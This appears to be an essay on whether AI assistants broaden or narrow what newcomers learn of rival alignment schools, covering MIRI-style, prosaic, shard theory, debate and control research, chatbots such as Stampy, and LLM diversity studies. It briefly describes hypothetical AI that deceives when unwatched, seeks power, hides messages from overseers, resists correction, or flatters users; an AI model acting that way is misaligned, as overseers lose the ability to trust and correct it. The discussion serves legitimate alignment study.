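# Do AI assistants widen or narrow what newcomers learn of rival approaches to AI alignment?

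## The rival schools and how newcomers used to find them

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their builders and users want, and keep doing so once the systems are more capable than their supervisors. Companies, universities and government institutes employ alignment researchers, but the field has no accepted method. Its researchers are divided into schools, which are groups that share a view of what makes alignment hard and which work would help.

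Newcomers, people who are learning the field and have not yet settled on an approach, now often start by asking an assistant. Here, "assistant" means a general-purpose chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. Some people think assistants help newcomers easily find schools they would otherwise have missed. Others think assistants repeat the same few approaches, oversimplify the positions of small groups and replace reading. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing which schools exist and how newcomers found them before assistants.

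### Why there are schools at all

Alignment researchers want methods that work on AI systems clever enough to behave well only while someone is watching. Such a system could pass a test and still misbehave when unwatched, so researchers learn less from a passed test than an engineer learns from loading a beam until it breaks. They have to guess what these systems will be like before choosing what to work on, and their guesses differ.

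Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, published that December, covers about 70 research agendas and grades these guesses on a scale from Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reaches its answers, its goals are short-sighted, and the frightening capabilities are harder to produce than alignment. In the worst case, systems commonly seek power, deceive without practice and hide messages to one another in ordinary text. "Pessimistic" covers the cases in between. Two people at opposite ends of the scale can agree on every published experiment and still think each other's work is close to useless.

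### Four schools

The MIRI-style view is named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley whose best-known writer is Eliezer Yudkowsky. People who hold this view think that aligning superhuman AI is very hard and that present methods will probably fail. In the last log of the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, set out one version of the reasoning for Yudkowsky to correct. In his version, people will keep improving AI until it reaches general intelligence. Then either the world ends or someone uses the AI for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop every careless developer. Either outcome requires plans with enormous effects, and making such plans requires a system that can forecast consequences, foresee obstacles and search for ways around them. Training selects for impressive results, but this does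 not determine what the plans aim at. Most aims give a system reason to survive and gain power at humanity's expense, and no remedy proposed so far prevents this. Yudkowsky objected to the label "main argument", and what MIRI has claimed is still in dispute. MIRI's researchers long recommended mathematical work on the nature of agents, but more recently they have mostly argued for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Newcomers usually start with Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022).

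Prosaic alignment, by contrast, plans for advanced AI built by scaling up methods like today's. Paul Christiano, then working with OpenAI, argued in *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016) that such AI may well arrive without any new insight into intelligence. If so, he argued, researchers can work on the real problem now, by experiment, and would be foolish to wait for a theory. The work he and others recommend includes training on human judgements, better ways of supervising capable models, and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. The largest present-day branch is what Arb Research call iterative alignment: adjusting a model's outputs, seeing what goes wrong and adjusting again. They estimate that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on it, and they list the assumptions that would justify it, including that progress is smooth, that deception is hard without practice and that human-like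 concepts form during training. Not everyone in the school would accept that list. The label "prosaic" covers anyone who plans for this kind of AI, including Christiano, who has done much of his work on worst cases.

Shard theory is younger and smaller. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner gave its main statement in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). They claim that training gives a system many context-dependent values ("shards") rather than a single goal copied from the reward. They argue mainly from how humans learn. A baby whose brain rewards a sip of juice comes to want juice when juice is around, rather than growing up to pursue the reward signal itself. If AI systems learn in a similar way, the useful work is to find out which training histories produce which values, and to look for those values inside trained networks. In 2023, Turner and colleagues looked for them in a small network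 that had learned to reach cheese in a maze. They found internal signals that tracked the cheese and steered the network elsewhere by changing those signals. Someone who accepts the theory has less reason to expect an AI to pursue one alien goal to the end, which is the scenario behind much MIRI-style writing.

Debate is a specific proposal developed within prosaic alignment. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner. The central claim is that, in the limit, truth is easier to argue convincingly than falsehood, because an honest debater can keep narrowing the dispute until it rests on one step the judge can check. Irving and colleagues drew an analogy to complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them.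 A judge with limited time who inspects a single answer can settle problems in the class NP, those with quickly checkable solutions. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can in principle settle anything in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is far larger. In their toy experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one of them lying, chose them.

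The recommended work is to design and test such protocols with both human and AI judges. Debate's supporters have worried most about the objection that a dishonest debater may build an argument so long that nobody can find its flaw. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving designed a 2025 variant, prover-estimator debate, partly to address this.

### What else belongs on a fair list

At least three more schools deserve a place. Researchers in agent foundations try to formalise ideas such as agency, goals and decision mathematically, so that they can say what an aligned system would be before anyone builds one. Theirs is the technical programme closest to the MIRI-style view. Interpretability researchers study the inside of trained networks, but they disagree about how. Some want to reverse-engineer a model completely, while others use lighter tools on concrete problems such as detecting a hidden goal,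 an approach that Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes on its *Pragmatic interpretability* page. Brain-like AGI safety is largely the work of Steven Byrnes, who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to resemble the brain's own learning system and wants to find the circuitry behind human social instincts and adapt some of it.

The sizes are very uneven. These are the figures on Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the website that accompanies the review:

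| Agenda | Papers and posts listed | Estimated full-time staff | Case it aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (interpretability) | 44 | 50–100 | average |
| Reverse engineering (interpretability) | 33 | 100–200 | worst |
| Agent foundations | 10 | no estimate | worst |
| Debate | 6 | no estimate | worst |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 6 | 1–5 | worst |
| Shard theory | no entry | no entry | no entry |

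The last row matters when testing an assistant. Arb Research sorts the field by type of solution, and shard theory appears only as a cross-reference under "character training and persona steering". Prosaic alignment is also a cross-reference, although hundreds of people do it. An assistant that leaves out shard theory in 2026 could be ignoring a school, or it could be giving a fair picture of where people now work. The judgment depends on which list the tester uses, so testers should choose the list before asking the question.

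A minority position may have few supporters, or it may take up little of the text a model learned from. Brain-like AGI safety has few supporters. The MIRI-style view has two decades of essays behind it but little current technical work of its own. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* page counts how many agendas would help with each of thirteen problems, taken from a list by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple that comes close to the MIRI-style reasons. It finds 29 agendas for goals that fail to carry over to new situations and 26 for systems that fool their human supervisors. Six address the worry that a capable system will naturally resist correction, one addresses the worry that any act strong enough to prevent catastrophe needs dangerous capabilities, and none address the worry that the necessary plans would be too complex for people to check. The problems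 that the most agendas address are ones that prosaic researchers also recognize. A description of the field in proportion to the work done would therefore give the least space to the points that set the MIRI-style view apart.

These counts are rough. The reviewers say they are not specialists in most of what they cover, spent about two hours on each entry, and mostly capture work on problems that people can already write papers about. They also used language models to filter and sort links. A commenter speaking for AE Studio, a company with its own entry, pointed out under the LessWrong post of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that the three paper titles and the critique listed in that entry appeared to be made up. The reviewers have since corrected the entry. The review is still the best current overview, and I expect most newcomers to be better off with it than without.

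### One point on which they contradict each other

Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that fairly narrow AI systems might become good enough to do alignment research, and so help save the situation, without the long-range planning that makes an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky replied in the MIRI log that such systems are "dangerous in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing", however narrowly they do it. He compares asking for a safely weak system that performs a world-saving task to asking for water that isn't wet.

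Shah disagrees, though he accepts that high-impact plans need the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky fears. He expects AI to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to deep planning, and he takes Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. If the change is gradual, he thinks partial measures raise the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes lethal, and that there is a real chance they will hold long enough. He calls the claim about alignment research a major crux and wishes the debate had spent more time on it.

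Which side a newcomer reads may shape their choice of career. Someone who has read only Shah's side may reasonably conclude that the most useful thing they can do is get a job automating alignment research at an AI company, while someone who has read only Yudkowsky's may just as reasonably see that job as part of the danger.

### Whether meeting the ideas changes minds

The best-known recent evidence on exposure comes from a survey of AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience or publications and got 111 responses. He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk. Many knew little of the vocabulary: 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard of it. The term means the tendency of systems with very different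 goals to want the same things on the way, such as survival and resources. (The abstract's figure of 21% who "had heard of" it is really the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

Respondents who were less familiar with alignment concepts tended to be less concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (the supervision of systems more capable than the supervisor), 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

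Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the data fit other explanations equally well. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, so concern may produce the familiarity. The correlation may also reflect who responded. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single safety fellowship. On a five-point scale, they rated the "overstated" statement 1.57 on average, while academics rated it 3.27. If these researchers chose their work out of concern and learned the vocabulary there, they could account for much of the correlation without anyone having changed their mind.

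The survey included an experiment that could have shown whether reading a short text changes people's views. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts: Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's scenario of the near future, or, as a baseline, a *Wired* article with nothing about AGI. Views moved slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, roughly 22 per text, and five minutes of reading may be too little to change views, so the result doesn't show that exposure has no effect either. Field also asked only about concern, not about which school people found convincing. The survey therefore supports only modest conclusions about newcomers: many capable people have not met the basic ideas, and naming a school to them may not change what they believe.

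### The routes before assistants

Before AI assistants, people mostly found the schools through forums, courses, mentors and reading lists. The claims here about which schools each route favored are inferences from how the route works, not from counts of what newcomers encountered.

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the oldest of the forums, in 2009, and its members later set up the Alignment Forum for researchers. MIRI-style writing was there from the start, and shard theory appeared there as a series of posts. Readers first saw what other members had voted up, though they could also read opponents' arguments in the comments. People who stayed within academic machine learning could miss all of it. In Field's survey, 70% of the academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field also cites interviews by Vael Gates, who found that machine-learning researchers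 prefer technical material by their colleagues to philosophical argument. Such readers would tend to end up with prosaic work if left to choose for themselves.

Everyone who took a course followed the same syllabus. The most influential course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, began in 2021 with a curriculum by Ngo, which small groups worked through week by week. The curriculum covered several schools, each in the proportion its editor thought right, and much of it dealt with learning from human feedback, oversight and interpretability.

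Of all the routes, mentorship probably gave newcomers the deepest knowledge of one approach and the least exposure to others. In programmes such as MATS, which pairs trainees with established researchers, a newcomer applied to work with a particular person and learned that person's approach by working on it. In the wider field, researchers seldom collaborate across such divides. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics, the neighbouring field concerned with present harms such as bias. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. The study did not look at schools within alignment, so these figures are only suggestive here.

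Reading lists reflected their compilers' interests. MIRI's old research guide sent people to logic and decision theory. The postdoc at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI who wrote *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* calls it "likely biased" towards the areas the author knows best. These older routes were narrow, but unlike an assistant's answer, a reading list usually had a known compiler, so a newcomer could go looking for someone who disagreed.

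### How developers make an assistant, and what retrieval adds

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast number of web pages, books and papers. A position that fills many pages leaves a stronger trace in the model than one that fills few, whatever its merits. Developers then post-train the model to answer questions by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding answers that human raters or other models prefer, or that fit written principles. Post-training affects how long an answer is, how cautious it sounds and which of the things the model could say it does say. The iterative-alignment teams that Arb Research describe do this work daily, so a newcomer who asks an assistant about the MIRI-style view is using a product of methods that MIRI-style researchers expect to fail. That is a reason to check the answer for slant, though it doesn't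 show that the answer is slanted. With retrieval, software also searches the web or a fixed library when the user asks a question, and the model answers from the documents it finds as well as from memory. This can bring in a small school or a recent paper that left little trace in training. However, a search engine then makes part of the selection, and the post-trained model still writes the summary, even in the chatbots that some groups have built to search only alignment texts.

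## The case that assistants widen access, and what to compare them with

Newcomers can only choose among schools of thought they have heard of. Before assistants, hearing of a small one took luck or a lot of reading. People who think assistants widen access start from the claim that this difficulty has almost disappeared.

### The optimistic argument

Arb Research admit that their own review of the field is "still too long to read". A newcomer who asks an assistant for the main approaches to alignment gets a list within seconds and can then ask for two paragraphs on any item. When a summary is this quick to get and read, it is worth looking at a school that will probably turn out to be wrong. Many people who would not spend a weekend on brain-like AGI safety out of mild curiosity would spend two minutes on it. This depends on the assistant mentioning the school, which two measures test. Default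 coverage is the share of the schools that an assistant names in reply to an ordinary question, and coverage on request is the share it names when the user asks for alternatives.

The literature is also hard to read. The debate paper uses complexity theory, posts on shard theory require knowledge of how training by reward works, and MIRI-style essays use their own vocabulary. Most of Field's respondents had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence". An assistant can explain such a term in a sentence, and try a different example if the first one doesn't help. But an explanation of a school's views is only useful if the school's members would accept it. This depends on its fidelity, which is how closely a summary matches the holders' own account of their position, reasons and qualifications.

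Newcomers also arrive with objections, and a book can't answer each reader's. In June 2024, someone in São Paulo asked Stampy, a chatbot that volunteers built to answer questions about AI safety, why a superintelligent AI that badly wanted to fulfil its objective wouldn't just change the objective. The question appears in *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a project member's notes on how visitors used the chatbot. MIRI-style writers have a standard reply, which is that the system would judge the change by its current goal, and by that goal the change looks like a loss. But a newcomer would need to know which essay contains that reply. A mentor could explain it in a minute, and so can an assistant, at any hour and without making anyone feel stupid. The risk is that the assistant gives way because the user seems attached to the objection. This would be one kind of lean, a consistent tilt in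 an assistant's answers toward one side, such as its developer's or the user's.

An assistant can also argue for a view when asked. A newcomer can ask for the strongest case for the MIRI-style view, then for the strongest reply from someone like Shah, then for Yudkowsky's likely answer to that. Few mentors would argue equally well for their own school and for its rivals. Fidelity and lean both matter here, because an assistant might give one side its best argument and the other a weak one, and a newcomer would find it hard to notice.

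Finally, people with no mentor and no local group can use an assistant. A game programmer in Cape Town asked Stampy for advice on moving into AI safety, and other visitors wrote to it in Spanish and Chinese. Those visitors probably had few other people to ask. But if most people without mentors consult the same two or three models, each could learn of more schools than before while all of them learn of the same ones. *The Beast With A Billion Votes*, a hopeful forum post about how the public will learn of AI risk, predicts that ideas will spread faster than ever, including some that could not spread before, and that people will "increasingly turn to the same few LLMs for argument". Its author welcomes both changes because they expect the models to get AI safety right. A member of a small school has less reason to welcome them, so it matters whether different newcomers get different lists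 of schools.

An assistant can widen access even if a newcomer learns only the name "shard theory", because they can then search for it later. The larger hope is that an easy first look leads to closer study, which requires the newcomer to open a primary text, meaning the paper, book or post in which a school's own members set out their view.

I find the argument hard to fault as an account of what assistants can do. The disagreement is about what they actually do when a newcomer asks an ordinary question, and what the newcomer stops doing as a result.

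### Chatbots built for newcomers

Some people in the field built on this argument. In early 2023, ArthurB offered $5,000 on LessWrong for the best chatbot that could talk newcomers through the usual mistakes about AI risk (*Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo*, 2023). ArthurB reasoned that people would not read the long introductory essays but might talk to a chatbot that could draw on them. It should have infinite patience, search LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar sites, and write an answer that "reflects the content and opinion of the data".

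ArthurB's bounty asked for something closer to a tutor who corrects errors, which is not quite what optimists about access have in mind. ArthurB argued in the comments that such a program would more often be irrelevant to the views prevalent on LessWrong than at odds with them. *Chatbot with Your Data* (2023), written by a developer who responded to the bounty, describes it as a request for a chatbot to educate people "on the different approaches" to AI safety and alignment. Another commenter wanted the field to have as few education providers, and as uniform a language and understanding, as possible. Someone else pasted most of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* into GPT-4 and told it to agree. All of these would help a newcomer learn, but only a chatbot that presents different approaches would help them compare schools.

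Three students at McGill University built AlignmentSearch in response to the bounty, though another entry won. They split a public collection of alignment texts into passages of around 220 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Software converted each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a user asked a question, the software converted it too, found the passages with the closest embeddings, and sent them to ChatGPT with instructions to answer from them and cite them. The students attached the author and title to every passage, so that when a user asked about Christiano's view of interpretability, the software could find his writing even where the text didn't mention his name. Embedding the whole collection cost them about $50.

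Based on their own use rather than a test, the students reported that the program was a massive improvement over plain ChatGPT and that its answers were at least as good as those of GPT-4 or Bing's chatbot. When a reader complained that the program had trouble with basic questions, the students agreed that it sometimes did.

AlignmentSearch soon became part of a larger project. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had founded AISafety.info, a site where volunteers write answers to common questions. Its team joined others who had built prototypes, and on 22 December 2023 a member who writes as markov announced the result in AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot*. The chatbot used the same method as AlignmentSearch, with some additions for beginners. Users could hover over common jargon to see definitions written by people. They could also choose among three levels of difficulty, which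 changed the model's instructions but not the passages it was given. Each answer ended with follow-up questions that volunteers had already answered. The team warned that this was a very early prototype and that its answers could be wrong despite the citations.

The choice of texts matters at least as much as the software. *AI Alignment Research Dataset* has 14,271 entries in the version its maintainers describe. It includes material from MIRI's website, Yudkowsky's own site, the Alignment Forum, selected LessWrong posts, OpenAI and DeepMind research pages, academic papers and the AGI Safety Fundamentals readings. The maintainers caution anyone training a model on the collection that its LessWrong posts overemphasize doom and existential risk. The same imbalance would affect a chatbot that retrieves from it. The MIRI-style view probably fills a larger share of a library like this than of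 the field's current technical work, so a curated library can introduce a new imbalance even as it corrects another.

Retrieval by similarity can also leave out whole schools. A newcomer who asks "What is shard theory?" should get passages about shard theory, but one who asks how researchers plan to align AI gets the passages that most resemble that question, and these could all come from one school or even one author. Neither team described a step that reserves a place for each school. I expect such a chatbot to do much better when the user already has a name to ask about, which is when a newcomer needs the least help finding alternatives.

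The AISafety.info team writes in *What is this site about?* that it tries to represent "all of the major positions" where the field is substantially divided. That is a better commitment than most developers of general assistants make about alignment in particular, but it leaves the editors to decide which positions are major. The policy also applies most directly to what volunteers write. According to *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the site's chatbot now gives a human-written answer when the site has one and generates an answer only when it doesn't.

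The chatbot has outlasted most prototypes of its time. It first ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and had moved to Anthropic's Claude by July 2024. A copy of the home page in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* shows that the site still offered the chatbot on 20 March 2026, with the advice to "always verify its sources". AlignmentSearch's makers let theirs lapse and sent users to Stampy. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where AISafety.info had also posted the announcement, a reader asked whether other tools had superseded the chatbot. To a large extent they have, since general assistants now search the web and cite what they find. Stampy still differs from them mainly in its curated library.

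The best record of how people used Stampy is a set of informal notes on screen recordings from June to August 2024. Many visits were very short. Some visitors picked a suggested question and seemed to read the answer. Fewer went on to another question, and it was almost always a suggested one too. The reviewer found Stampy's replies to sincere questions from people outside the project satisfactory, although a user in Iowa had to rephrase an unusual proposal about making interactions less zero-sum several times before getting a relevant answer. The reviewer worked with the project, developers' tests made up much of the early traffic, and nobody asked the visitors what they had learned.

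Even so, judging by the notes, the suggested questions seem important. In March 2026 the home page suggested asking whether AIs are conscious, what an intelligence explosion is and what the orthogonality thesis is (the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal). A visitor who clicks on all three learns some useful things, but none of the questions calls for a comparison between schools. People who open a general assistant to ask about alignment are probably more motivated than people who land on a website, so the short visits are weak evidence about them. But they tend to ask whatever occurs to them, and a newcomer is unlikely to ask about a school they have never heard of.

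### Compared with what?

Suppose an assistant names four approaches to alignment and the newcomer remembers them all. Whether this widens the newcomer's exposure depends on what they would have done without the assistant.

Without an assistant, some newcomers would have done nothing, and for them almost any answer is a gain. Others would have searched the web and opened a few results, which takes longer but lets them read a school's own pages. Researchers have compared how varied models' answers and search results are, but only on other subjects. Other newcomers would have taken a course that covered several schools, or worked with a mentor who might have mentioned rival schools only to explain why they are wrong.

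The table below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. It shows what an average newcomer retains of the first section's seven approaches a month later. A newcomer can "reproduce an argument" if they can explain a school's main reasoning well enough that one of its members would accept the explanation.

| What the newcomer does | Schools recalled (of 7) | Arguments reproduced | Change in recall if they use the assistant instead | Change in arguments |
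|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the assistant | 4 | 1 | – | – |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| Web search | 3 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Course | 6 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Mentor from one school | 2 | 1 | +2 | 0 |

The assistant's answer is the same in every row. It widens exposure for someone who would otherwise have done nothing, but narrows it for someone who would have taken the course. Compared with the mentor, it adds two names but no understanding, and a simple count doesn't measure how much better the mentor's student probably knows the one argument.

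The average effect then depends on who the newcomers are. If 70% of them would have done nothing, 20% would have searched the web and 10% would have taken the course, switching everyone to the assistant raises average recall by 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.1 schools per person. In a more committed group, where 20% would have done nothing, 20% would have searched and 60% would have taken the course, the change is 0.6 + 0.2 − 1.2 = −0.4, a loss of 0.4 schools per person. People who disagree about whether the same assistant helps could therefore both be right, if one is thinking of the general public and the other of course applicants.

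I suspect this accounts for a good part of the dispute, because the people who argue about it mostly came into the field through forums, courses and mentors, and they compare the assistant with those. Most people who ask an assistant about alignment would probably not have used any of those sources otherwise.

The table also assumes that the assistant replaces the other route, but a newcomer can use both. Someone who takes the course and asks an assistant about the confusing parts keeps the course's breadth and may well add to it. They lose out only if the assistant replaces something they would otherwise have done, most likely the week's reading. So for someone already on a good course, whether they still do the reading matters much more than how many schools the assistant names.

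Different people need different comparisons. A newcomer deciding how to spend an evening should compare the assistant with whatever they would otherwise do that evening. A funder choosing between a chatbot and another round of a course should compare the two at equal cost. Someone who wants to know whether assistants have narrowed the field as a whole should compare them with the mix of routes newcomers used before, which nobody recorded at the time.

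### The trial that would measure the effect

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of what assistants teach newcomers about rival approaches to alignment, either by counting the approaches that assistants name or by following the people who ask. In the 2024 essay *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who thinks models help beginners more than experts, called for a more systematic study of what models can and cannot help with in safety research. A study of newcomers would fit that description and would not be especially difficult to design.

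The researchers would recruit people who want to learn about alignment and have not settled on an approach, such as applicants to an introductory course. They would randomly assign each person to an assistant, a web search without AI answers, a short course, conversations with a mentor, or a waiting group. Assignment should be random because people who choose an assistant may differ from people who choose a course, for example in patience. Everyone except the waiting group would get the same number of hours. The researchers would fix the list of rival approaches beforehand and record which model and version people used, since developers change them often.

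A few weeks later, participants would write down every school they could remember on a blank page, because a multiple-choice list would remind them of names they had forgotten. Each would then explain the main argument of two randomly chosen schools. Members of those schools would grade the explanations without knowing who had learned by which route. To find out what participants had read, the researchers could ask about details that appear in the primary texts but seldom in summaries, which would be more reliable than asking participants whether they had read the texts.

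After six months or a year, the researchers would ask each person which approach they had chosen and what they had applied for. They should look at the spread of choices within each group as well as each person's knowledge. If everyone in the assistant group knew five approaches and chose the same one, the average knowledge score would be high even as the field narrowed.

Such a trial would need hundreds of people. For a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² people, where δ is the difference in schools recalled and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the standard deviation is 1.5 schools and the researchers want to detect a difference of half a school, each group needs about 141 people, or about 700 across five groups. Field's reading experiment had far fewer. A trial of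 career choices would need even more people. To detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share choosing a minority position, each group would need about 290 people at the final follow-up, and more at the start because many would drop out.

Keeping the course group from using assistants would be harder than recruiting the participants. By 2026, many people in that group would ask an assistant about the readings even if the researchers told them not to. If 40% did so and got the full effect, a true difference of half a school would shrink to 0.3, and the number needed per group would rise from 141 to about 390. The researchers could accept this and measure the effect of offering people an assistant rather than of using one. They could instead give the course group an assistant that only answers questions about the assigned texts, though that would test a different product.

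Part of the question can be studied without volunteers. Anyone with a list of alignment approaches can ask an assistant the same ordinary question fifty times and count the approaches it names.

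## Checking which schools an assistant names

An assistant answers the same question a little differently each time, so a single conversation is poor evidence of what newcomers generally hear. In an afternoon, a tester with a spreadsheet and a list of schools can count how often an assistant names each one over many conversations. Three groups of researchers have made similar counts on other subjects, from physicists to school mathematics, and their results suggest what to expect and where the count can go wrong.

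### Running the count

The tester lists the schools that will count before seeing any answers, because afterwards it may be tempting to drop a school the assistant did not name. The examples below use eight schools: the seven approaches from the first section and control, an agenda for which Arb Research list 22 papers and posts. Control researchers assume that an early powerful AI is misaligned and actively trying to get around its safeguards, and they look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.

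The next step is to write questions a newcomer might really type, such as "What are the main approaches to AI alignment?", "How do researchers plan to make very capable AI safe?" or "I'm new to alignment. Where should I start?" None should contain the name of a school or ask for disagreement, since either would already be a request for alternatives.

The tester puts each question to the assistant about fifty times, each time in a new conversation with memory of earlier chats switched off. Ten times would be too few to find the rarer schools. If an assistant mentions a school in 5% of its answers, there is a 60% chance that the school will appear in none of ten answers (0.95¹⁰), but only an 8% chance that it will appear in none of fifty. Percentages based on fifty answers are still rough, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for a school that appears in half of them. The tester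 should also record the model, its version, the date and whether web search was on.

Marking the answers takes some judgement. "Some researchers doubt that today's methods will work on superhuman AI" describes the MIRI-style view without naming it. A newcomer can't easily search for a view without knowing its name, so it makes sense to record names and descriptions without names in separate columns. It also makes sense to have two people mark some of the same answers to see how often they disagree.

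The tester measures default coverage in two ways. The first is the share of the list that an average answer contains, which is what a single newcomer sees. The second is the share that appears in at least one of the fifty answers, which can be much larger. To measure coverage on request, the tester continues each conversation for a fixed number of turns with a question like "What other approaches are there?" and counts again.

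Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) draw almost the same distinction in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*. A model's "accessible" diversity is the range of valid answers it gives to ordinary prompts. Its "latent" diversity is the range a persistent tester can extract by forbidding every answer the model has already given. Default coverage is accessible diversity expressed as a share of a list. Coverage on request lies between accessible and latent diversity, because few newcomers would bother to forbid answers.

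### What models offer without prompting

Kirsten and colleagues tested ten models, ranging from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to a tiny open model with three billion parameters. In their main task, they asked for a short article, biography, poem or story about a well-known member of a profession, a quote from one, or just a name. They combined six professions with these six formats to make 36 prompts, and collected 100 answers to each prompt from every model. They used GPT-4o to identify the person each answer was about, then checked the names against Wikipedia's lists of chemists, composers and so on. If a person wasn't listed, they used GPT-4o to judge whether that person was real and well known.

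In ten answers to the same prompt, the models gave between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its short articles about a physicist. The ten models together named between 2% and 24% of the people on each Wikipedia list.

The other task used nine mathematical problems that people have solved in several ways. Each model wrote ten proofs for each problem, and GPT-5 sorted the proofs by strategy. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models kept producing Euclid's proof, although the literature contains at least 200. Euclid's proof is correct, so a test of accuracy would not have detected this repetition.

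Raising a model's "temperature", which makes it pick less likely words more often, hardly widened the range of names. At a higher temperature, Gemini 3 opened its story about a chemist quite differently, but the chemist was still Lavoisier. Small changes of wording also made little difference. Replacing "a" with "any" in a prompt changed the average number of names from 33.2 to 32.7. The kind of request mattered more. Going by the published ratios, GPT-5.2 gave one name across 100 answers when asked to name a well-known computer scientist, two when asked for an article about one, and nine when asked for a quote. A tester therefore needn't worry much about exact wording but should include several kinds of question, since "Where should I start?" may bring up different schools from "What are the main approaches?"

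Two of the researchers checked 100 of the automatic labels by hand and agreed with every one, so mislabelling probably doesn't explain the narrowness.

### When the user asks for alternatives

The professions task also had versions in which the user wanted variety. In one, the user asked "Can you suggest a different person?" nine times in the same conversation. In another, the user asked for ten responses at once. In the strictest version, the user started a new conversation each time, listed everyone the model had named so far and told it to avoid them.

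All of these methods produced more valid names, and a simple follow-up question did about as well as the forbidden list. With ten answers in each case, the average number of valid names per prompt rose from 2.9 for the repeated ordinary question to 8.2 with follow-up questions and 7.8 with the forbidden list. Asking for ten names at once also helped every model, but less. Its median total gain over the 36 prompts was 51 names, compared with 83 for follow-up questions and 85 for the forbidden list.

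This is encouraging for people who think assistants widen access, because models can evidently produce many more valid answers than they ordinarily give. In the most extreme cases, 100 ordinary answers contained 1% as many names as 100 rounds with the forbidden list.

Pushing a model for more names also leads to repeats and errors. Over 100 rounds with the forbidden list, 22% of rounds produced no new valid name, usually because the model repeated someone it had been told to avoid. The rate was 5% for Gemini 3 and 42% for Qwen 3. Qwen 2.5 was the smallest model, and 71% of the names it produced were invalid. It once named Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher. Anyone would notice that error, but a newcomer probably wouldn't notice if an assistant invented a plausible alignment programme. Testers should keep a column for schools that nobody can trace.

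This problem arises sooner when the list is short. Wikipedia has thousands of composers, so a model can keep naming them for a long time. An assistant that has already named all eight schools can only repeat itself, divide a school into parts or make something up. A tester who keeps asking until the assistant has no schools left to name will learn mostly about what it makes up, so testers should fix the number of turns in advance and keep it fairly small.

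Kirsten and colleagues suggest that the two measures together help show why an assistant leaves schools out. If default coverage is low and coverage on request is high, the assistant can name the schools but omits them when answering ordinary questions, which users can fix by asking for them. If both are low, the model may never have learned about the missing schools, and asking again won't help much, though web search might.

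An assistant may name another school without adding much new content. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, looked at this in teaching materials by comparing maths problems and essay feedback from six models with 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by experienced teachers. They sorted the maths problems by what the student has to do, such as compute a value, interpret a graph or find the mistake in someone else's reasoning. About 49% of the curriculum problems were computation problems, compared with 81% of the models'.

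Tan and colleagues also tried two ways of asking for variety. In both, they requested twenty problems at once. In one, they also asked for an estimate of how probable each response was, and in the other they included an instruction to represent "diverse instructional values". The share of computation fell to 64%, about halfway to the human figure, but problems that ask students to analyse reasoning, connect two representations or create a problem themselves stayed about as rare. Vocabulary grew much more than the variety of tasks did. For example, "interpret" problems used 91% more distinct words but still made up less than 5% of the total. When they replaced names and numbers with placeholders, between a quarter and a half of the two leading models' apparent gain in varied wording disappeared.

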